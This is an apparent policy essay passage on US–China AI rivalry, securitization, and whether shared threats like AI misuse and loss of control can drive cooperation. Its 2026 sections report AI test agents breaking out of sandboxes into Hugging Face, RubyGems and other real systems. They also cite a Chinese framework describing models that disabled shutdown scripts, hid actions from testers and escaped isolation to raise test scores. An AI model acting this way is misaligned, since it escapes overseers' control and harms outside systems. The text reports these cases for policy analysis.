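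On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The proposal is looser than Lutnick's letter, which covered access itself. It also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases, so it would not recall the models that worried the House chairmen. The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse.

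Both governments now say they restrict AI exports partly to prevent misuse, and they may be sincere. But a control that keeps a model away from terrorists usually keeps it away from the rival country too, and the rival can't easily tell whether the control is meant mainly to prevent misuse or to gain an advantage. Officials in Beijing could read the American chip controls as an attempt to keep China weak, and officials in Washington could read the Chinese draft as retaliation.

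### Why it is hard to go back

In *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, Hansen (2012) explains why established security policies are difficult to undo. Once institutions are in charge of handling a threat, nobody needs to keep arguing that it exists, so critics have no new claim to challenge. Secrecy also hides facts that might change the public's mind. The House report has a classified annex whose contents most readers cannot judge.

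Institutions have been forming around AI for several years. The House created the Select Committee in 2023 to examine competition with China, and the Pentagon has committed to Maven for the long term. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, asked Congress in April for new AI offices with enough staff and influence to carry out "the President's mandate for AI dominance". The U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026) would require reports on how many AI chips China makes and which factories make them. Few of the people who write such reports will want to recommend reducing their number, though their work may be excellent.

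Some companies also have a commercial reason to support restrictions, whatever they think of the danger. American developers of open-weight models would gain customers if Congress banned Chinese competitors, and Huawei would probably lose sales if Chinese labs could buy Nvidia's best chips again.

Dissenters also risk looking disloyal. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, lost his security clearance in 1954, and his opposition to a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb counted against him. Nothing comparable has happened over AI. But when a chairman speaks of "Chinese Communist AI models", a manager who picked one because it was cheap also has to defend the choice against suspicions of disloyalty.

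Leaders with a hawkish reputation have more freedom to loosen security restrictions. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government got 25 per cent of the revenue. This turned part of a security policy into a business deal, and his party mostly put up with it. Even so, Washington kept chip controls out of the 2026 talks with China.

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), the article summarised in the blog post mentioned above, draws a further lesson from nuclear weapons. When scientists invented them, people disagreed about how dangerous they were. By the time most people agreed, governments had built their defences around these weapons and would have found it very hard to give them up. The risk of nuclear war in any one year also seemed low, so each government could leave the problem to the next. AI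 could follow the same path if each new model brings large gains and only a small chance of disaster.

### Four ways out

Desecuritization is the reverse process, in which an issue returns from emergency politics to ordinary bargaining. Hansen found four forms of it in earlier research, and AI fits some of them better than others.

Wæver based the original idea on détente, which Hansen calls "change through stabilisation". The superpowers recognised each other's positions, which let them handle some matters as trade or culture rather than security. Washington and Beijing might similarly agree to treat consumer AI apps or academic exchanges as ordinary business while still competing over military systems. But Wæver thought détente was possible only when "the fundamental structure is stable". By the 1970s each superpower could destroy the other and expected to remain able to. Neither the United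 States nor China knows what AI will be able to do in three years, so it is hard for either to feel secure enough to relax.

In replacement, one threat fades as another takes its place. Some theorists think this always happens, because political communities need an enemy. Hansen cites research on Turkey, whose leaders stopped treating Syria and Iran as threats as they grew more worried about northern Iraq. Terrorists or a runaway AI system could similarly replace China as the main danger in American eyes. This seems the most realistic route in the near term, because neither government would have to trust the other's intentions. Bessent's focus on "non-state actors" suggests such a shift. So far, though, American officials have mostly added new threats while still treating China as one. The House chairmen worry about both Beijing and criminals using Chinese models.

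The most ambitious form is rearticulation, in which a political settlement removes the reason for fear. Denmark and the German states fought wars over their border in 1848–50 and 1864. A referendum in 1920, followed by protections for the minorities on both sides, eventually made the border a routine matter. No comparable settlement exists for US–China rivalry over AI, and one would probably have to deal with Taiwan. Smaller disputes might be easier to settle. American companies accuse Chinese labs of using the outputs of American models for training without permission. The House chairmen call this stolen intelligence, but the two countries could in principle handle it through contracts and lawsuits, as happens with many other disputes about copying.

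The form Hansen finds most troubling is silencing, in which an issue drops out of security discussions without being resolved and the people at risk lose attention and help. After the civil war in Sierra Leone, aid agencies and their local partners described women who had fought as victims or camp followers. Men who had fought received money to help them return to civilian life, because officials feared they might restart the war, but most of the women did not.

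Something similar could happen to loss of control. Biden's 2023 executive order listed a model's ability to evade human control among the dangers it covered, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Lutnick then took the word "safety" out of the institute's name. The administration has not dropped the subject entirely, since the Action Plan has a section on research into controlling AI. But these changes show why moving AI out of national security would not necessarily help. Officials might stop talking about loss of control while their armed forces kept buying AI.

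### How much of this is only talk?

Securitization theory has never been popular among American scholars. Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, calls it underdeveloped and too apolitical in its approach to rhetoric, although the bloggers say it has influenced their own work. Stritzel (2007) argued that its ideas did not yet form a consolidated theory.

A more practical objection is that officials talk about AI as a security matter because it is one, and that gentler language would change very little. AI mattered to armies in the war with Iran, for example. According to the House report, a hacker used a Chinese AI tool and a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026. CNAS (2026) points out that another DeepSeek model complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly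 all of them.

Aschenbrenner makes a stronger version of the point. He argued that any government worried enough about superintelligence to want a treaty would also see how much power was at stake. *Against Aschenbrenner* criticises his essay for using the phrase "national security" 31 times and "humanity" only 6 times, but if he is right, different wording would not remove the incentive to race.

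He is right that framing can't create or remove military value, but it does affect which response a government chooses. Zhipu's model could lead Congress to fund better cyber defences, restrict all open-weight models with dangerous skills, or restrict only Chinese ones. The choice depends partly on whether its members think the danger is hacking or China.

Treating AI as a matter of national security can also make people safer. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government that fears AI-designed germs and orders its companies to limit what their models can do in biology. The government acts to protect its own citizens, but the limits protect foreigners too. If Washington made AI companies guard their models against Chinese spies, the models would also be harder for terrorists to steal. Governments dismantled their own biological weapons programmes for national reasons before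 they negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. The National Security Commission on AI emphasised competition, but it also recommended that the United States seek commitments from Russia and China that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

Security agencies also have money, secure facilities and quick access to leaders, all of which would help in a loss-of-control emergency. And diplomats who would once have ignored the dangers of AI now pay attention to them, as when the UN Security Council took up the subject in September 2026.

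Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells still prefer to manage most AI risks through ordinary regulation. Biden's order required developers to report large training runs and test results without a declared emergency, much as drug companies and aircraft makers report to their regulators. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think governments would probably need to treat AI as a security threat before they registered, monitored and controlled every system above a certain capability. A cap on the most capable systems would need at least that much control. The politicians most willing to impose a cap may therefore be those who already see AI as a security threat, and many of those in Washington see China as the threat.

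## Do shared threats make rival states cooperate?

A shared danger sometimes brings rivals together, but usually in circumstances that differ from those of AI. People who think the United States and China could cooperate on AI risk often assume that rivals facing the same danger will work together against it. Psychologists have tested this idea on children and economists on students, while political scientists have looked for evidence of it in two centuries of alliances and wars.

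### The Robbers Cave experiment

In the summer of 1954 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif studied 22 boys at a camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma. The boys were eleven or twelve years old, had never met and came from similar families, so that differences in background would not explain any hostility between them. They thought it was an ordinary camp.

*Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1954) describes how the staff first kept two groups of boys, the Eagles and the Rattlers, apart. The groups then competed in a tournament for prizes only one group could win. Soon they were trading insults, fighting and raiding each other's cabins. The staff tried bringing them together for meals, a film and fireworks, but the boys used these occasions to insult each other.

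Hostility fell only when the staff introduced "superordinate goals", which both groups badly wanted and neither could reach alone. When the camp's water ran short, both groups had to deal with the problem. They pooled their money to hire a film, and when the truck that was supposed to fetch their food wouldn't start, they got it going together.

Sherif reported in *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* that during the conflict almost no boy named a friend from the other group. After the shared tasks, 23 per cent of one group's friendship choices and 36 per cent of the other's went to former opponents. The harshest ratings, such as that all of the other group were "stinkers", fell from 21 to 1.5 per cent of ratings in one group and from 36.5 to 6 per cent in the other. But this took a series of tasks, and after the early ones the groups went back to quarrelling as soon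 as they had solved the problem.

The evidence from the Robbers Cave experiment is thinner than its fame suggests. Behavioral Scientist's *Journey to Robbers Cave* lists three camps, held in 1949, 1953 and 1954. At the 1953 camp, the boys had made friends before the staff divided them. When the staff tried to provoke them, the boys blamed the adults, and Sherif ended that experiment early. He based his conclusions about conflict on the other two camps. Perry (2018), in *'Behind the mask of science is the art of narrative'*, describes finding some of the campers sixty years later and having to tell them that they had been in an experiment. She complains that most accounts turn the boys into "stand-ins for countries". Damn Interesting's *Not Your Average Summer Camp* mentions another criticism, that the groups might have turned on each other if they had failed at the shared tasks.

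The result is hard to apply to states, mainly because the tournament was over before the shared tasks began. The United States and China would have to cooperate on AI while still competing over it. Starting the truck also gave neither group an advantage, and the staff had chosen problems they knew the boys could solve, which nobody does for states.

In 1949, Sherif found that a common enemy united the groups. He decided against using one in 1954 because he thought uniting some groups against another leads to larger conflicts in the long run.

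### Enemies in common

International relations scholars have studied common enemies much more than common hazards. In *The Origins of Alliances*, the political scientist Stephen Walt argued that states ally against whichever state threatens them most, which may not be the most powerful one. In his balance-of-threat theory, a state seems more threatening if it is strong, close, well equipped to attack and apparently hostile. Walt tested the theory on Middle Eastern alliances between 1955 and 1979 and found that shared ideology and foreign aid mattered less than threats.

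The United States and China are one of the best examples of rivals cooperating against a shared threat. They had fought each other in Korea and disagreed about Taiwan, but both feared the Soviet Union. Soviet and Chinese troops clashed on their border in 1969, and Richard Nixon visited Beijing in 1972. By the early 1980s, American listening equipment in western China was monitoring Soviet missile tests for both countries.

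Under Walt's theory, the two governments might cooperate on AI if both feared a runaway system more than each other. But China already has a large economy, growing armed forces and a declared aim of ruling Taiwan, while a superintelligence does not yet exist and nobody knows what it would do. A government that reasoned this way today would probably worry more about the other country, and might respond by building more AI.

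*What is the enemy of my enemy?* (2007), by Zeev Maoz and co-authors, used network analysis of relations between states from 1816 to 2001 to test the saying that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. It found that states that shared both enemies and allies were disproportionately likely to be allies and enemies of each other at the same time. Greece and Turkey, for example, both joined NATO in 1952 out of fear of the Soviet Union, yet came close to war over Cyprus in 1974 and over an uninhabited islet in 1996.

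Maoz and his co-authors found that such mixed relationships were more common between strategic rivals, neighbours and states of similar strength. Trade, democracy in both states and shared membership of international organisations made them less common. This is mildly encouraging for separating AI risk from US–China competition, since cooperation and enmity often coexist. But states in mixed relationships were more likely to come into conflict.

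In all this research the common enemy is another state. Allies can deter or defeat it, and each usually wants the other to be stronger. In 1943, for example, Washington welcomed increases in Soviet tank production. If humans lost control of AI, the danger would come from the two rivals' own laboratories, so a stronger partner might also be a more dangerous one. In 1987 Ronald Reagan told the UN General Assembly that countries would quickly forget their differences if aliens threatened the world. Uniting against AI risk would be harder, because the two superpowers are building AI themselves.

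Terrorists fit the theory better because they are a third party that both governments want to defeat, though they might be using an American or Chinese AI model.

### What kind of public good is AI safety?

If one country makes AI safer, people elsewhere benefit too, whether or not they helped. Economists call such a benefit a public good. Whiteside (2009), reviewing Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, gives the classic example of a lighthouse. One ship can use the light without leaving less for others, and the keeper can't easily stop any ship from using it.

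Barrett, an economist, classified global public goods by whose efforts they depend on. The last column applies his types to AI.

| Type | What it depends on | Example | In AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single best effort** | One state, or a few, doing the job well | Diverting an asteroid | Finding a reliable way to control advanced AI |
| **Weakest link** | The state that does least | Eradicating smallpox | Keeping dangerous models away from terrorists |
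| **Aggregate effort** | Everyone's efforts added together | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | Reducing the total number of risky training runs |
| **Mutual restraint** | States agreeing not to do something | Not testing nuclear weapons | Not building superintelligence |

A best-effort good hardly needs an agreement. If American researchers found a reliable way to control advanced AI, they could publish it without waiting for China. But the method would protect people only if every developer of dangerous systems used it, so its adoption is closer to a weakest-link good.

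Preventing misuse is mostly a weakest-link problem. If American companies guarded their models perfectly but a Chinese lab released an equally capable one with open weights, terrorists would download the Chinese model. But only a few countries can train the most capable models, so far fewer governments have to cooperate at first than in the smallpox campaign, which had to reach every country.

The probability of loss of control affects how much the outcome depends on the weakest link. Suppose each country has an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, so the total risk is 9.75 per cent. If one country cuts its own chance to 1 per cent, the total falls to about 6 per cent. If the other does the same, it falls to about 2 per cent. Each country's precautions lower the total by about 4 percentage points whatever the other does, as with an aggregate-effort good, so one country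 could reduce the risk substantially on its own.

Now suppose each country's chance is 90 per cent. If only one of them cuts it to 1 per cent, the combined chance falls from 99 to about 90 per cent. Nearly all the reduction comes when the second country does the same. So the more dangerous a government thinks AI is, the less it can expect to reduce the combined risk without its rival.

A ban on superintelligence would require both the United States and China to hold back, so each would need to verify that the other was complying. Both would also have to give up something that might make them more powerful, whereas a country that helps divert an asteroid gives up only money.

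### When nobody knows where the danger starts

People might still restrain themselves if they could see a disaster coming. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this with 400 students in Germany, who played for real money in groups of ten. Each student started with €31 and could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15.

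An equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. If everyone bought that many, each student finished with €32.50. If nobody bought any, each finished with €16. A student who cheated while the others bought exactly 15 chips each would save €6 but lose €15.75, because the group would miss the target. Fear of that loss kept most students from cheating.

In other groups the students knew only that the danger point was somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, with every value equally likely. Each extra chip in that range lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to each student on top of the usual 5 cents. An expensive chip was therefore worth €2 to the group but only 20 cents to the student who paid €1 for it.

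Students who knew the danger point avoided disaster in 18 of 20 games. In the 20 games where they didn't know it, disaster was certain in 16 and at least 80 per cent likely in the other four. The groups that didn't know it set higher targets than the others but bought about half as many chips, and most of their members bought fewer than they had pledged. Uncertainty about how much they would lose, between €10 and €20, made no significant difference.

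In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) varied how precisely the students knew the danger point. When students knew it was exactly 150, eight of ten groups avoided disaster. When they knew only that it was between 145 and 155, four groups made certain of avoiding disaster, and the other six each had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding it. When the range was 140 to 160, every group failed. In the narrower range, an expensive chip cut the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, which made it worth €1.55 to its buyer. In the wider range, it was worth only €0.80, less than it cost.

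Learning more about the danger later can help, but only if the information is precise. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), Hurlstone, White and Newell had 240 people play a ten-round game in groups. When players knew that the danger point was $120, 90 per cent of groups paid that much. When it could be anywhere from $0 to $240, only 30 per cent did. Other groups started with that wide range and learned halfway through that it was narrower. Of these, 40 per cent paid $120 when the new range was $84 to $156, and 70 per cent did when it was $108 to $132. With ten groups of each kind, even the larger rise could be chance.

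Groups can fail to avoid a disaster even when they know the danger point. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports a later experiment with 750 people in which avoiding disaster cost three quarters of the players' money. Only 64 per cent of groups succeeded when they knew the danger point. When they didn't know it, 28 per cent contributed enough to avoid disaster if the danger point was at its expected value.

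AI resembles the games in which players don't know where the danger point is. Nobody knows how capable a system has to be before its developers lose control of it, or even which capabilities matter most, and experts disagree about how likely each possible danger point is. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* describes an experiment in which cooperation fell especially sharply when players didn't know these probabilities. Tests that showed fairly precisely when a system would become uncontrollable might therefore encourage cooperation more than better estimates of the damage would.

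The students also had an easier task than the United States and China in one respect, because they had no reason to worry that others would gain more than they did.

Cooperation on AI might be easier in two other respects. First, having fewer players leaves less room for conflict between private and common interest. In a group of ten, a €1 chip creates this conflict if it is worth between 10 cents and €1 to each player, but with two players it does so only if it is worth between 50 cents and €1. Second, the potential loss is larger. If each student had stood to lose €150, an expensive chip would have been worth €1.55 to its buyer even with a range of 100 to 200, so self-interest would have favoured paying. A government might similarly accept burdensome limits now without knowing exactly where the danger began, but only if it believed strongly enough that AI could kill everyone.

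### US–China conduct over COVID-19

The Covid-19 pandemic tested whether a common threat would make the United States and China cooperate. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths, directly or indirectly, in 2020 and 2021. The two countries had cooperated on disease before. American epidemiologists worked with their Chinese counterparts in Beijing after the SARS outbreak of 2003, and both countries sent medical teams to fight Ebola in West Africa in 2014. But by 2020, Reuters reported, the United States had cut its disease-control staff in China by more than two thirds.

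Secrecy did damage from the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. On 3 January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the new disease. Chinese laboratories had already sequenced the virus, but the genome became public only on 11 January, when the virologist Zhang Yongzhen released it without official permission. The authorities closed his laboratory the next day for "rectification". Moderna, an American company, used the published sequence to design its vaccine in two days.

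The United States and China later blamed each other for covid-19. On 24 January 2020 Donald Trump, who had just signed a trade deal with China, praised its transparency. By mid-March the disease was spreading in the United States. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the American army had brought it to Wuhan, and a few days later Trump was calling it the "Chinese virus". The G7 foreign ministers then failed to agree on a joint statement because the United States wanted to call it the "Wuhan virus". The UN Security Council took until July to support a worldwide ceasefire, largely because the United States and China disagreed over whether to mention the WHO.

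The two countries competed over vaccines, though they could have treated them as a best-effort good and both used whichever worked best. In July 2020 American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers with a long campaign of theft, and said the hackers had recently looked for weaknesses in the networks of companies working on vaccines. China never approved the American and German mRNA vaccines for general use on the mainland, though its own vaccines were less effective. In 2024 Reuters revealed that the American military had secretly used fake social media accounts to make Filipinos distrust China's vaccine. This is good evidence for the sceptics' fourth premise, since the military was willing to discourage vaccination in a pandemic to weaken a rival's influence.

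Some cooperation survived the pandemic, as scientists in the two countries kept publishing together and Americans bought huge quantities of Chinese masks. The pandemic also differed from a superordinate goal, which neither side can reach alone, because each government thought it could largely protect its own people by closing borders and developing vaccines. Closing a border would do much less to stop a runaway AI system. But the two countries handled the pandemic badly even though the virus was never one of the main things they were competing over. If an AI system escaped from a Chinese or American data centre, officials in that country would have the same reasons to hide the accident, and officials in the other would have the same reasons to assign blame.

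### When a shared danger does lead to cooperation

Rivals cooperate most readily when each has something the other needs. In the late 1950s the American virologist Albert Sabin had a promising oral polio vaccine but couldn't easily test it in the United States, because many children there had already received Jonas Salk's vaccine. Polio was a growing problem in the Soviet Union, where millions of children were unvaccinated. Sabin gave his virus strains to Soviet scientists, who vaccinated about ten million children in 1959. The work helped both countries and gave neither a military advantage.

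When states are tempted to let others do the work, those that cooperate need a way to penalise those that stay out. The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer. According to Times Higher Education's *Prisoners to me, me, me*, it worked because the health benefits were massive, the cost to industrialised countries was modest, poorer countries received compensation and members could use trade sanctions. Barrett and Dannenberg explain that a country will want to join if sanctions would cost it more than it would save by staying out, as long as it expects others to join.

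Such a threat would be hard for the United States and China to use against each other. Washington already withholds most of its best AI chips from China, so it has less left to withhold. It could offer to sell more of them in return for safety commitments, but the chips would also help China catch up. China could threaten to stop exporting rare earths, as it did in the 2025 trade war, but it would then be using one of its strongest sources of leverage in the rivalry to enforce an agreement meant to be separate from that rivalry.

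Without sanctions, cooperation depends more on both governments fearing the shared threat. In 1969 Chinese leaders could see the Soviet divisions on their border, and the boys in the Robbers Cave experiment could see that their water had stopped. No AI accident has yet given Washington and Beijing comparably clear evidence that losing control of AI would threaten them both.

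## Do Washington and Beijing see loss of control and misuse as common threats?

Both governments describe misuse by terrorists and criminals as a common threat. They differ more over loss of control. Chinese officials regularly warn about it. Trump mocks the idea, but some of his officials take it seriously enough to raise it with China. So far, neither government has done much to restrain its own leading companies because of the risk of losing control.

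### The accidents of 2026

The closest thing to a shared alarm came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports that Hugging Face reconstructed the attack and counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. OpenAI also confirmed that its agents were involved in an incident in May at RubyGems, which distributes software for programmers. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests.

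Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, described the defence to the UN Security Council in September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that his team first tried closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they fought the attack with an open model from China. The safeguards, which were meant to prevent misuse, had made it harder to respond to a loss of control.

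The intrusion was a loss of control in the broad sense. It did not meet the narrower definition in the *International AI Safety Report* because people regained control without extreme cost. Borenstein (2026) reports in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* that a UN scientific panel used the incident as evidence in a brief warning of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm.

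### What has China said and done?

In 2023, China told the UN Security Council that AI should not become a "runaway horse" (Zhang, 2026, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*). China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 focused mostly on spreading AI and helping poorer countries use it, but it also proposed sharing information about threats and preparing for emergencies. Two months later, China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles.

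TC260, a national standards committee, replaced that framework on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of the internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The new version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), is more specific about loss of control. The committee writes that AI is starting to improve itself, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of this will exceed their ability to foresee and control it. It describes models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, hid what they had done from testers, or escaped isolation and broke into real outside systems to get better test scores. The last example sounds much like the attack on Hugging Face, though the committee names no company or country.

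Xi took the same position at the White House on 24 September, when he told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI and that it "must be kept under human control", according to the Chinese account quoted by Stan (2026) in *'Always under human control'*. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University came close to stating weak separability in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). He classed chips, computing power, models and export controls as areas of competition, and AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control over agents as shared risks.

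These statements commit China to little. TC260's framework is guidance, and the committee calls innovation and development the first priority. China's binding rules deal mainly with other dangers. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The technical standard for these assessments lists 31 risks, most of which concern political content, discrimination and people's rights.

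The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in mainland China. A lab might well lose control of a very capable system before releasing it, as OpenAI did during an internal test. China's rules are therefore good evidence that the government will burden its companies to control what AI tells its citizens, but weak evidence that it will burden them to prevent a loss of control.

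### What has the United States said and done?

On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Borenstein reports that he compared people who fear AI with people who warn about global warming. Stan notes that he had called fears about AI a hoax earlier that month. On 24 September, before his talks with Xi, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). He uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, including ordinary chatbots.

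Trump did not explain how prosecutors would act as a guardrail. He may have been thinking of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remarks that executives could be criminally liable for what their companies' agents do, according to AI Governance Institute's *AI Governance Weekly* (2026). The threat of prison might make executives more careful, but prosecutors usually act after the damage is done. The main American hacking law punishes people who break in intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have meant to break in. The Justice Department also has little power over a lab in Hangzhou.

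Washington's other measures, including the model tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are mostly voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework that would let companies give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it stated that it created no licensing requirement. The administration's most burdensome step, that month's controls on Anthropic's models, targeted misuse by foreigners.

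The clearest binding American rules on loss of control come from the states. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades their control, and to report serious incidents to the state. California can't negotiate with China, but *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that the state's choices in carrying out the law will affect AI governance well beyond its borders.

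Other American officials have been less dismissive than Trump, who says the danger is imaginary. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or create new global governance, but he presented this mainly as an objection to global institutions. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*, he said international dialogue must not drift towards global governance. The same week, Bessent said the United States had proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

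### The Security Council session of 23 September

France, which held the Council's presidency, called the meeting during the annual gathering of world leaders in New York. It was the Council's first session on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, gave evidence with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) has the fullest list of what these witnesses wanted.

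| Speaker | Main requests |
|---|---|
| **Yoshua Bengio** | A common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one; agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
| **Sam Altman, OpenAI** | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks; fast incident reports; secure channels for warning of new vulnerabilities |
| **Dario Amodei, Anthropic** | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; ways for states to verify each other's commitments; common tests for misuse and loss of control, with notification of serious incidents |
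| **Clément Delangue, Hugging Face** | Mandatory sharing of full records of what agents did; more open-source AI |

Bengio also called for governments to license the most advanced AI, Stanciuc reports. He rejected the companies' claim that competition gives them no choice, saying they had promised to slow down if they could, and that they can. Altman agreed in part, telling the Council that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. He also said that competing countries had cooperated before when faced with a powerful new technology, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

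Nearly everything in the table would leave companies free to build what they like, except licensing, because a government could refuse a licence. Neither Washington nor Beijing took up licensing. Kratsios told the Council not to constrain AI, while Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said the executives were right and promised to make the subject central when Britain leads the G20 in 2027.

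China's ambassador, Fu Cong, urged countries to act against terrorists, extremists and criminal gangs who misuse AI, and said humans must keep the final decision over its military use, according to Xinhua's Chinese summary of his speech. But he also criticized countries that form exclusive technology blocs and make others take sides. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes him as accusing unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony".

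Zhang wrote that day that the Chinese labs DeepSeek and Moonshot were also expected to speak, but Xinhua's account mentions neither. American companies admitted to the Council that their own products might escape control, but apparently no Chinese company made a similar admission.

### Where Chinese and Western scientists agree

Scientists from the two countries have found it much easier to agree. Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading Chinese and Western researchers, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

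At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, they proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, covering both loss of control and misuse. For example, a system should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, deceive its developers, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or help people build weapons of mass destruction. In Shanghai in July 2025, they warned that some systems had already shown signs of undermining their creators' control, and asked governments to agree on red lines that outsiders could verify.

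A separate group of researchers has set out a plan for technical work on these concerns in *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). The plan includes methods for estimating the risk of losing control and for monitoring highly capable systems.

The dialogues show that people trained in both countries can reach the same view of the danger from the same evidence. They are weaker evidence of what governments think, because the organisers invite people who already take AI risk seriously and a signature doesn't bind anyone's employer. Some participants do have official roles, though. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who has signed several of the statements, leads a committee that advises the Chinese government on AI governance.

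### Why is misuse easier to agree on?

If a terrorist group uses AI to design a pathogen, both governments can blame the terrorists. The United States and China acted together on a similar danger in 2004, when they joined a unanimous Security Council vote for Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors. Amodei's proposed ban would extend the same idea to AI. Both countries have already renounced biological weapons by treaty, so they would give up almost nothing by accepting the ban unless one of them is secretly violating that treaty.

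Agreeing on a remedy is harder. A treaty ban would not bind terrorists, so it would achieve little unless companies also made their models refuse dangerous requests and kept the most capable ones from being stolen. TC260 itself notes that people can remove or weaken the safeguards in open models. But China's leading labs release many such models, and Fu urged other countries to do the same, so a strict rule against dangerous open models would hurt China more than the United States. Delangue's experience is an argument against such a rule, since an open Chinese model helped his company when closed American ones would not.

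The two governments may also mean different things by misuse. Bessent has talked about "non-state actors". Chinese officials include them, but Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that Fu has also opposed using a technological advantage to violate other states' sovereignty or interfere in their affairs. An American cyberattack on China would presumably count as misuse in this sense. A joint promise to prevent misuse could hide this disagreement for some time.

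A loss-of-control accident is likely to come from one of a country's own leading companies. The sandbox breaches that preceded Bessent's remarks involved agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. If Washington said that such accidents threatened the world, it would strengthen the case for limiting the companies it relies on to stay ahead. Beijing risks less by saying so while all the well-known accidents are American.

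This doesn't mean Chinese labs are safer. American companies published much of what is known about their own accidents, but a Chinese lab whose agents escaped might tell only the government.

### How much should anyone believe these warnings?

A warning is weak evidence of fear if a government that wasn't afraid would give it too. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Chinese leaders truly fear losing control of AI. Suppose also that leaders who feared this would call for human control 95 per cent of the time, and leaders who only wanted to look responsible would do so 80 per cent of the time. Hearing Xi make the call should then raise the observer's estimate only to 54 per cent. If Beijing instead held back its own best labs, which fearful leaders would do 40 per cent of the time and the others 5 per cent, the estimate should rise from 50 to 89 per cent. These numbers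 are invented, but they show why actions that unafraid leaders would rarely take deserve much more attention than speeches.

There is little evidence for the sceptical view that China talks about safety to slow down the United States, which leads in AI. A government with that aim would probably ask for a pause or a cap on the most capable models, but Beijing has rejected American calls to slow down. Trump said that leaving AI alone was China's position as well.

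It is more plausible that China uses AI safety to win over other countries. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg reports that one founding member, Pakistan, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology, a remark aimed at least partly at American chip controls. TC260's framework lists export controls by "individual countries" among the security risks of AI. China also wants the UN to lead on AI governance, and it has a veto in the Security Council and many friends in the General Assembly. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's position even with Xi's, a comparison Beijing would welcome.

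Chinese leaders may still fear the risks of AI, even if they also enjoy looking more responsible than Washington. The warning in *Qiushi* is harder to explain as diplomacy than a speech in New York, because Party officials at home read the journal.

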